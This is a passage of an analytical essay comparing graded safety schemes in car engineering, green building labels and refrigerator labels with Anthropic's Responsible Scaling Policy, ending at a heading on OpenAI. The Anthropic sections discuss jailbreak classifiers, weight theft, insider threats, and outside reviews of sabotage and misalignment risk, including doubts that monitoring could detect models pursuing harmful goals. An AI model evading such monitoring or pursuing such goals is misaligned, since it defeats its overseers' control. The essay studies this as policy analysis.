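When engineers merge several similar safety goals into one, the merged goal takes the highest level among them. To guard against optimistic ratings, the standard also requires engineers to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt, as Schranner and colleagues point out. However, the car maker's own staff decide whether a doubt is reasonable.

Colleagues also check the ratings. The SAFARI assessments had gone through internal peer review and the projects' quality procedures before Wu et al. obtained them. *SafetyLens* (2020) describes several teams discussing a single level, and notes that the level can change later in development. Having more reviewers should catch more of the careless ratings, though reviewers in the same company work under the same budget.

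Shared ratings reduce this problem because they take some decisions away from the project team. The German car industry association publishes a catalogue that gives each driving situation an exposure class. Schranner and colleagues use it to rate driving on a slippery road E3 and driving straight ahead on a normal road E4. A team that follows the catalogue has less freedom to lower an exposure rating by dividing situations into narrower ones. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes the American guidance, SAE J2980, as covering severity, exposure and controllability. Khastgir and colleagues found that the 2015 version had only a single table for severity and no guidance on exposure or controllability. SAE revised the guidance in 2018.

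Azevedo and colleagues describe how a car maker can set ASILs for its components and pass them to suppliers as requirements. A supplier then has little chance to lower a hazard's rating, but the car maker still can.

The law provides a partial check on understated ratings. In the mailing-list discussion *a public beta phase*, Ellims (2016) quotes the safety engineer David Ward as saying that European rules do not require ISO 26262, but that the international regulations on braking and steering require a high-level demonstration that complex electronic systems are safe. An authority that sees only such a demonstration may never examine the individual ratings. Liability should also discourage understatement, because the standard requires a stated reason for every rating, and a court could read those reasons after a crash. This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, as is the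 argument that costs push ratings down.

Some pressures raise the assigned level. Ellims and Monkhouse note that people tend to focus on the worst case they can imagine, which raises severity ratings. Automation raises controllability ratings, because a person who isn't driving can't correct a fault. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) reports that suppliers face stricter and more expensive requirements when their components go into automated vehicles, even if the components aren't part of the automation and fail in the same ways as before.

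Car makers have a motive to understate ratings, since higher levels clearly cost more, and there is fairly strong evidence that they have the opportunity, since experts can disagree by several levels. However, none of these studies documents a car maker that did so. The rules meant to prevent understatement are better documented than their effects. None of the studies compares ratings before and after a review, or compares ratings from companies that use the shared catalogue with ratings from those that do not.

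The SAFARI collection is the closest thing to outcome data. Most of its hazard assessments ended at QM and none went above level C, although unwanted acceleration is among the hazards that can reach level D. The engineers may have been too lenient, but the ratings could also be accurate, because each assessment covers one specific situation and many situations are mild. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the ratings that different car makers gave to the same fault in the same situation.

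## Green building and energy labels, where stopping at a threshold can be measured

Unlike the software and car schemes, green labels for buildings and appliances are based on a published score or measurement, so researchers can count how many buildings or refrigerators just meet a cut-off and how many exceed it.

### How a building earns its level

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary certification scheme run by the US Green Building Council (USGBC). A building must meet fixed requirements and then earns points for features its owner chooses, from bicycle racks to the clean-up of a contaminated site. The point total determines the building's certification level.

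| Level | Points needed in versions 2.0–2.2 (out of 69) | Points needed in the current version (out of 110) | Estimated extra cost of the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 26 | 40 | 0.66% |
| Silver | 33 | 50 | 2.1% |
| Gold | 39 | 60 | 4.4% |
| Platinum | 52 | 80 | 6.5% |

The cost estimates come from Rysman, Simcoe and Wang's *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, which took them from earlier work based on 2003 data. The paper also cites a study in which buildings with a green rating earned about 3% more rent and sold for about 16% more than similar buildings without one.

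Outside reviewers decide whether to grant each LEED point, mostly by reading documents. Metropolis, an architecture magazine, notes that LEED has never required much on-site checking of new buildings. Reviewers initially reject many points, so project teams often aim slightly above the cut-off for the level they want.

### Where the scores pile up

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, examined the scores of 5,238 new buildings under versions 2.0 to 2.2.

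| Cut-off | Buildings two points below | One point below | At the cut-off | One point above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 96 | 66 | 494 | 430 |
| Gold (39 points) | 150 | 48 | 523 | 437 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 6 | 1 | 65 | 65 |

Almost eleven times as many buildings scored 39, a LEED cut-off, as scored 38. Matisoff and colleagues found no such jump at an arbitrary score of 43. Rysman and colleagues saw the same pattern in 849 commercial buildings under a later version of LEED. The clusters had moved to the new cut-offs, so owners were clearly aiming at the levels.

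To estimate the size of the effect, Matisoff and colleagues removed the scores next to each cut-off, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and compared it with the actual counts. The two lowest scores in each level had 1,013 more buildings than the curve predicted, about 19% of the sample. But 171 of these were at the bottom of the Certified level, where there are no lower scores for comparison because LEED doesn't score buildings that fail to certify. Without them, the surplus is 842 buildings, or 16%.

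Matisoff and colleagues conclude that these owners added points to reach the next level, which made their buildings greener than they would otherwise have been. This fits the climbing hypothesis, though the climb is only a few points. However, the cluster at 39 may also include buildings that would have scored 43 if their owners had not stopped once they had Gold. The smooth curve suggests that there were many of these, because there were 463 fewer buildings than it predicted between 41 and 51 points, compared with a shortfall of about 280 between 35 and 38. Few of the missing 463 can have moved up to Platinum, where the surplus was only 54. The curve is too rough to show how many buildings scored higher because of the cut-offs and how many scored lower, since the cut-offs had already distorted the scores used to draw it. But it doesn't support counting the whole cluster as an improvement.

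Two of the same researchers later interpreted the clusters less favorably. *In the LEED*, by Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan, treats a surplus of buildings just above a cut-off as a sign that owners exaggerated their buildings' performance, and estimates that this happened with about one in ten of 4,486 buildings. Researchers would have to measure the buildings' actual performance to check this, because an extra point may come from a real improvement or from exaggerated paperwork.

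### The most common level is Gold

The four samples below cover different groups of US buildings. The first two come from Matisoff and colleagues and from Rysman and colleagues, and the third from Sandoval and Prakash's *The Gold Rush* (2016). The last, a small sample, comes from *Impact of Walk, Transit, and Bike Scores on the “Alternative Transportation” Credit* (2024).

| Sample | Certified | Silver | Gold | Platinum |
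|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings, versions 2.0–2.2 (5,238) | 21% | 34% | 40% | 5% |
| Commercial buildings, 2000–2014 (6,834) | 18% | 33% | 42% | 7% |
| All certified buildings as of 2015 | 14% | 33% | 45% | 8% |
| Existing office buildings, version 4 (216) | 16% | 21% | 52% | 11% |

The lowest level is not the most common in any of them. When owners stop just above a cut-off, it is usually the one for Silver or Gold. Gabe's *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability* summarizes earlier research, which tentatively concluded that owners first choose a level and then decide how far to exceed it, usually by very little. LEED owners therefore seldom settle for the lowest level, but they normally do only the minimum for the level they choose.

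The reason so many choose Gold is less clear, because it is neither the cheapest level nor the greenest. Outside demand is probably part of the reason, as it was for level 3 in CMMI. In *LEEDing Power Back to Communities through Green Building Codes*, Li advises local governments against broad requirements such as "LEED Gold-Certified", because builders can then choose points that do little for local goals. USGBC limited this freedom at the top level in LEED v5, which it launched in April 2025. According to AIA's *What You Should Know About LEED Version 5*, a Platinum building must also be fully electrified, highly efficient, powered by renewable energy and low in embodied carbon (the emissions from making its materials), whatever its point total.

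Owners also aimed higher over time. Flowers and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2016, the share of newly certified buildings at the lowest level fell from 43% to 8%, while the share at Gold rose from 23% to 45%. Each new building appears in the data only once, so the change comes from newcomers starting higher rather than from existing buildings moving up. The cut-offs stayed the same in this comparison while green technology became cheaper and more familiar, so a Gold building in 2016 may have taken less effort than one in 2004.

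Flowers and colleagues call this a "race to the top". They also cite a fall in the share of buildings in the surplus, from about 20% in the early years to just under 10% by 2010, after which it stayed roughly level. But the early figures are unreliable, because the method adds up the excess at scores with more buildings than expected and ignores the shortfall at scores with fewer, so random unevenness in a small sample looks like clustering. The 2004 estimate comes from only 101 buildings, and the sample didn't reach 350 until 2006. The shift towards higher levels is therefore better established than the decline in clustering.

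If competition drove the shift, owners should respond to the levels of nearby buildings. Rysman and colleagues found that they do. Owners tended to choose a lower level when earlier buildings in the area had high levels, and a higher level when those buildings had low ones. An owner who cannot stand out at Platinum may choose a lower level to save money. The effect was small, accounting for less than 1% of the total variation in owners' choices.

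### Would fewer levels have worked better?

Rysman and colleagues used their model to simulate what the 6,834 commercial buildings would have done if LEED had offered only two levels. They assumed that every owner does the minimum required for the chosen level, and numbered the levels from 1 (Certified) to 4 (Platinum) to calculate an average.

| Levels on offer | Buildings at the lower level | Buildings at the upper level | Average level |
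|---|---|---|---|
| All four | – | – | 2.39 |
| Certified and Silver | 1,111 | 5,723 | 1.84 |
| Certified and Gold | 3,347 | 3,487 | 2.02 |
| Certified and Platinum | 6,164 | 670 | 1.29 |

Removing Silver and Platinum moves 128 buildings up to Gold, but the other Silver buildings drop to Certified and the Platinum buildings drop to Gold, so the average falls. The best single step above the lowest level is Gold, which is demanding but within reach of about half the owners. Platinum is so demanding that most owners ignore it. Scoring each level by its minimum points instead of the numbers 1 to 4 gives the same ranking.

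This is the best quantitative evidence so far that intermediate levels can raise effort, but it comes from a simulation. The simulation keeps all 6,834 buildings in the scheme, so none can drop out as firm C did in the three-firm example. It also doesn't test a single pass mark at Gold with no lower levels, which critics of low tiers would prefer.

### Energy Star's single pass mark

Energy Star is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) label for energy-efficient products. It has one pass mark. A refrigerator earns the label if it uses a set percentage less electricity than federal law allows for its size and design. Refrigerator makers therefore face two thresholds, the legal minimum for efficiency and the voluntary pass mark.

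*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) studied full-size refrigerators sold in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Models clustered at the legal minimum efficiency and at the Energy Star threshold, and few exceeded that threshold unless the EPA had announced a stricter one. Each manufacturer tended to sell models at both levels, so the clustering does not reflect a divide between conscientious and careless companies.

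Manufacturers could often have done better than the minimum. Houde found 50 pairs of refrigerators, each pair from a single brand, that matched in size, design and features but used different amounts of electricity. The manufacturers could build the more efficient version but still sold the other. Retail markups in these pairs were roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points higher on labelled models, even after accounting for the difference in electricity use.

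Houde (2014), in *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, found that some buyers pay a premium for the label that far exceeds the value of the energy saved. Others consider electricity costs but ignore the label, and the rest ignore both. Exceeding the label's requirement earns no second label, so the buyers who care most about the label give manufacturers no reason to go beyond it. Houde also mentions the possibility that manufacturers hold back better technology so that the EPA will not raise the requirement.

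Air conditioners clustered at the threshold in the same way as refrigerators. Clothes washers also did so in 2005 and 2006, but later models tended to exceed it. Dishwashers showed a less regular pattern. The requirements for clothes washers and dishwashers combine energy and water use, which Houde suspects makes it harder to meet the threshold exactly. Weaker clustering may therefore mean that manufacturers had less control over the result rather than that they were aiming higher.

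The refrigerator figures also depend on what manufacturers reported. For most of the programme's history, manufacturers earned the label by sending the EPA a list of qualifying models. In January 2010, 21 refrigerator models lost the label after a competitor reported that two manufacturers had understated the models' energy use. The EPA introduced independent testing that year after government auditors found the programme too lenient, but some manufacturers could still submit lists.

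### What happened when the mark rose

To earn the EPA's label, a refrigerator had to use at least 10% less energy than the legal limit. The EPA raised this to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008, and it announced the 2008 change exactly a year ahead. When that change took effect, 1,193 of the 2,752 models at one large retailer lost their label.

Makers began to offer models that met the label's higher requirement in the year it was announced, and later withdrew those that had lost the label. The cluster of models moved from 15% to 20%, and over time fewer models were at the legal minimum.

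The best way to test whether firms had settled at a threshold is to raise it, and when the EPA did so, refrigerator makers met the new one quickly. Many models could evidently have been made more efficient with a year's notice, but makers had lacked a reason to do it. Some of the improvement may have come from technology that was not ready when the EPA set the previous threshold. But makers could have given up the label instead, and after each increase they stopped at the new threshold as they had at the old one. Efficiency rose in steps because the EPA kept raising the threshold. If it had left the threshold at 10%, most labelled refrigerators would probably have stayed close to 10%.

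### What does not carry over to AI safety

Electricity use has an agreed unit and LEED has a points system that its users accept, but AI safety has neither. A LEED owner can make up for missing energy points with points for water or materials. Strong protection against the theft of an AI model does not make up for weak protection against its misuse, so a single total would hide the gap that matters most. Even with a good score, researchers could not distinguish a cluster at a cut-off from chance, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

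The rewards for reaching a higher level also differ. A building's owner can recover some of the cost through lower bills and higher rents, and a more efficient refrigerator saves its buyer money. When an AI model's safeguards fail, much of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Customers have less reason to pay extra for protection that mainly benefits others, so the shift towards Gold among LEED buildings is a poor guide to what AI developers would do without outside pressure.

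A weak private reward may discourage moves to higher tiers. Matisoff and colleagues found that health-care buildings were less likely than others to move up to Silver or Platinum. They suggest that limits on what health-care providers can charge prevent them from recovering the cost. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, had a commercial reason to keep their label as the requirements rose, because it added 1% to 6% to a model's price. If a voluntary AI label carried no such premium, developers might drop it when its requirements became stricter.

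## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first AI company to publish graded safety requirements for its own models, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As with the levels for cars, a model with more dangerous abilities needs stricter safeguards. But car makers work to an international standard, whereas Anthropic writes its own levels, tests its own models and can change the policy with its board's approval. The policy is also voluntary. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in an AI newsletter, points out that breaking it carries no penalty beyond possible damage to the company's reputation.

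### How the levels work

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In 2023 its models needed ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy that it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

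Anthropic hoped its teams would build safeguards faster if they could not launch a model without them. It also hoped other companies would copy the policy, in what it calls a "race to the top". Both hopes apply the climbing hypothesis to a company that sets its own levels.

ASL-3 added two groups of safeguards. The first makes the model harder to misuse, mainly for people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) gives the plans it made for these safeguards in October 2024. They had four layers:

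- vetting of partners who need looser safeguards for legitimate work
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers as they appear
- slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards
- rapid repairs when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards

The second group protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic planned to require approval from several people for access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights to reveal intruders. It also planned to require provenance for software packages, and named SLSA as one framework it might use.

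RAND, a US research institute, ranks the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers a developer could withstand. SL1 is enough to stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should stop most operations by states with strong hacking abilities, and SL5 should stop even their top-priority ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund equate SL4 with what Anthropic used to call its ASL-4 security standard.

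### Moving up to ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons, but did not establish that it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. According to Obsolete, the company called the move "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. A company that wanted to stay at ASL-2 could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic chose the higher level, as ISO 26262 requires car engineers to do when they have reasonable doubt.

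Anthropic credits the policy for this. It reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and might have built similar safeguards anyway once its models became more dangerous. But it published its plans seven months before it needed them, which is consistent with the coming requirement driving the work.

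The 2026 revision kept these safeguards, and Williams and Freund conclude that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. If a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model. Anthropic has therefore not fallen back from ASL-3 so far, but its promise to maintain or improve those protections does not require it to move to a higher level, and neither does the "maintain or exceed" clause in CMMI contracts.

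Actual protection can still fall short of the stated level. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure came in one of the Risk Reports that the 2026 revision introduced. Mowshowitz, initially sceptical of these reports, now credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Without the report, outsiders would probably have kept assuming that ASL-3 was fully in place.

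### Changing the requirements

Anthropic relaxed some requirements before and during its move to ASL-3. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over better ones. Version 2.0 also removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers. Early signs that a model could survive and replicate on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and a new policy will contain some mistakes.

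The May 2025 change is harder to judge because of its timing. On 14 May, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the dangers from automated AI research at that stage did not generally depend on theft. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but a company with a deadline had an obvious reason to find it persuasive. Whatever the motive, the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet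 it. Version 3.4 again addresses insiders, promising to monitor critical AI development for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, but this applies to a later threshold than ASL-3.

A second dispute concerns Anthropic's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Obsolete asked why the policy still had no such definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". Anthropic later replied that the policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise had also covered, which would test whether a model was approaching ASL-4.

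Obsolete's charge that Anthropic backed away "quietly" is only partly fair. In the changelog for March 2025, the company said it would not keep the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". But the summary on its policy page mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider the thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards. The missing definition of ASL-4 matters more to the question of settling than how openly Anthropic dropped the commitment. Without it, a team at ASL-3 cannot budget for ASL-4, and outsiders cannot measure how far the team is from reaching it.

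### The end of the escalating levels

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher levels | Escalating ASLs, with ASL-4 never clearly defined | Safeguards specified only for the next step in capabilities |
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied pause in training and deployment | No commitment to pause |
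| Protection of weights against states (SL4) | Part of Anthropic's own commitments | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A doubling in the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Roadmap of non-binding goals |

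Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was broader, and let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

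Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because Anthropic needs evidence to depart from it, and competitors keep much of their security secret. If everyone knew exactly what competitors were doing, the two rules could lead to the same safeguards.

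Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to the public depends on all developers. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade governments to act, especially as US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

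The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does not show that SL4, which Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations, is unachievable.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It was right to do so, because an easy ASL-4 would have let the company advertise a higher level without much more protection. Keeping SL4 as a recommendation also lets readers compare Anthropic's plans with what it thinks the danger requires. But its teams no longer have to reach a higher level before launching a model, and Anthropic says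 this kind of pressure worked for ASL-3.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old levels created a bad incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. Car makers face the same temptation when they rate hazards. The problem is worse for AI because researchers are still working out how to measure what a model can do, whereas car engineers have lookup tables and years of experience with braking faults.

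The history of the AI R&D-4 threshold fits this argument. A model crossed the threshold if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The company then had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, doubling the pace of progress.

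This looks like moving the threshold as the model approached it, but as a precaution Anthropic had also promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6, and so did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

Claude Opus 4 is a counterexample, since Anthropic moved up to ASL-3 without proof that it had to. Cost may explain the difference, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready and affordable in 2025, while those for the next thresholds were expensive and partly undefined. Two cases cannot prove this, but they suggest that a developer is more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when it can afford the required safeguards.

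If so, smaller steps would help. Version 3.4 mentions possible earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards. Like the intermediate levels in LEED, these would give the company a goal it could reach before SL4. Anthropic has not added them.

### Was it better to drop the commitment?

Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. They see three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the exception, which would encourage it to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think making a promise the company will not keep is worse than being honest about its limits.

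Their own criticisms suggest a fourth option of making smaller commitments that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the launch of any model above a certain capability. Requiring board approval would take few resources. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic would not promise a long pause alone, but not why it avoided these smaller commitments.

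They also worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that a leading company thought the danger was serious. A report in which the company admits to high risk and still justifies the release would attract less attention. Others lost trust in the company because it had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund were less troubled by this, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

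Obsolete had raised a more basic objection in 2025, quoting an unnamed safety researcher at a leading AI company who expected voluntary rules to work only until companies approached human-level AI, when competitive pressure would override them. Version 3.0 is consistent with this prediction, since Anthropic kept the commitments it could already meet and loosened those that might have weakened its competitive position.

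The non-binding goals in the Roadmap are a partial answer. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is an improvement beyond ASL-3 that no higher level required. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and the work probably cost little compared with SL4 or a pause.

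### Matching competitors' safeguards

The new policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, while it has a significant lead |
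| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The third commitment, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", is the closest to a ratchet. Williams and Freund consider it a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. If those companies did, an affordable improvement at one would spread to the rest. The opposite happened with LEED, where owners tended to choose lower levels when nearby buildings had high ones.

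But the commitment covers only safeguards that burden Anthropic no more than they burden the competitor, requires strong evidence that they are better, and doesn't force a delay. The second applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so it doesn't apply if even one is careless. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, only the third applies, and that may well be the normal situation in AI.

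Matching also gives nobody a reason to go first, but competition for recruits might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers, though Amodei has an interest in the story. This incentive also works best for practices that recruits can see, and they would find it hard to tell SL3 from SL4.

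A relative standard can also leave every company's safeguards too weak for the danger, even if each company matches what its competitors find practical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes of Anthropic in general that one can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable, and found the evidence in the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 generally clear.

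*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing harmful goals was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

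The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

A low rating based on limited abilities, like a low ASIL for a minor fault, justifies modest safeguards only while the hazard stays small, and AI models are improving quickly. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's only specific plan for this type of risk is to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining danger in its Risk Reports. The policy specifies no stricter safeguards for when limited ability is no longer a good argument. If METR's best guess is right, Anthropic has not settled for weaker safeguards than this risk requires, but the policy would do little to stop it from doing so later.

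Anthropic can also avoid outside review more easily than these examples suggest. The policy requires it only for significantly redacted Risk Reports on highly capable models, so the company went beyond its own rules in seeking these reviews. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has also been able to request one. The July version of the policy weakened an internal check. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all its regular-clearance staff, but now has to share it with only 200 employees.

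Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly audit companies' safety claims yet. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. The same difficulty would affect new ASLs. An auditor could check whether a company had installed a required control, but not whether the control was enough.

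### The AI research threshold in late 2026

Since February 2026, the policy has had one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so a measure of progress that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

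Anthropic changed this threshold in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace only with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. The trend must also now seem "likely" to lead to even faster progress, where before this only had to seem possible. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement, not cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. That aim is sensible, but both changes can only make the threshold harder to reach.

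The new wording took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The margin is so small that the result depends on minor choices of method, most of which Anthropic makes.

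On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it declared that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling.

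Anthropic acted on expectations instead of waiting for proof. This earlier trigger is valuable because the company admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. The declaration also supports Anthropic's argument about incentives, since it came after the company had removed the most burdensome consequences of declaring. But securities law may also have influenced the decision, because a company selling shares to the public can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The public also cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's wider assessment.

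The safeguards that follow from the declaration are less strict than those Anthropic recommends for the industry. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and monitor all critical AI development, test its models' goals and behaviour, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. For the industry at the same threshold, it recommends security roughly at SL4 and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

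This is the closest Anthropic has come to settling. Anthropic says the danger will soon warrant roughly SL4, but it has not committed to reaching that level. Whether it has settled depends on whether SL4 is feasible for a company acting alone. Anthropic could help answer that question by publishing an estimate of what SL4 would cost and how long it would take.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had dropped its implied commitment to pause nine months earlier, so this is good evidence that it will sometimes accept a commercial cost when no rule requires it. However, the old commitment also covered training and tied the end of a pause to adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic can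 end this pause whenever it chooses.

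## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

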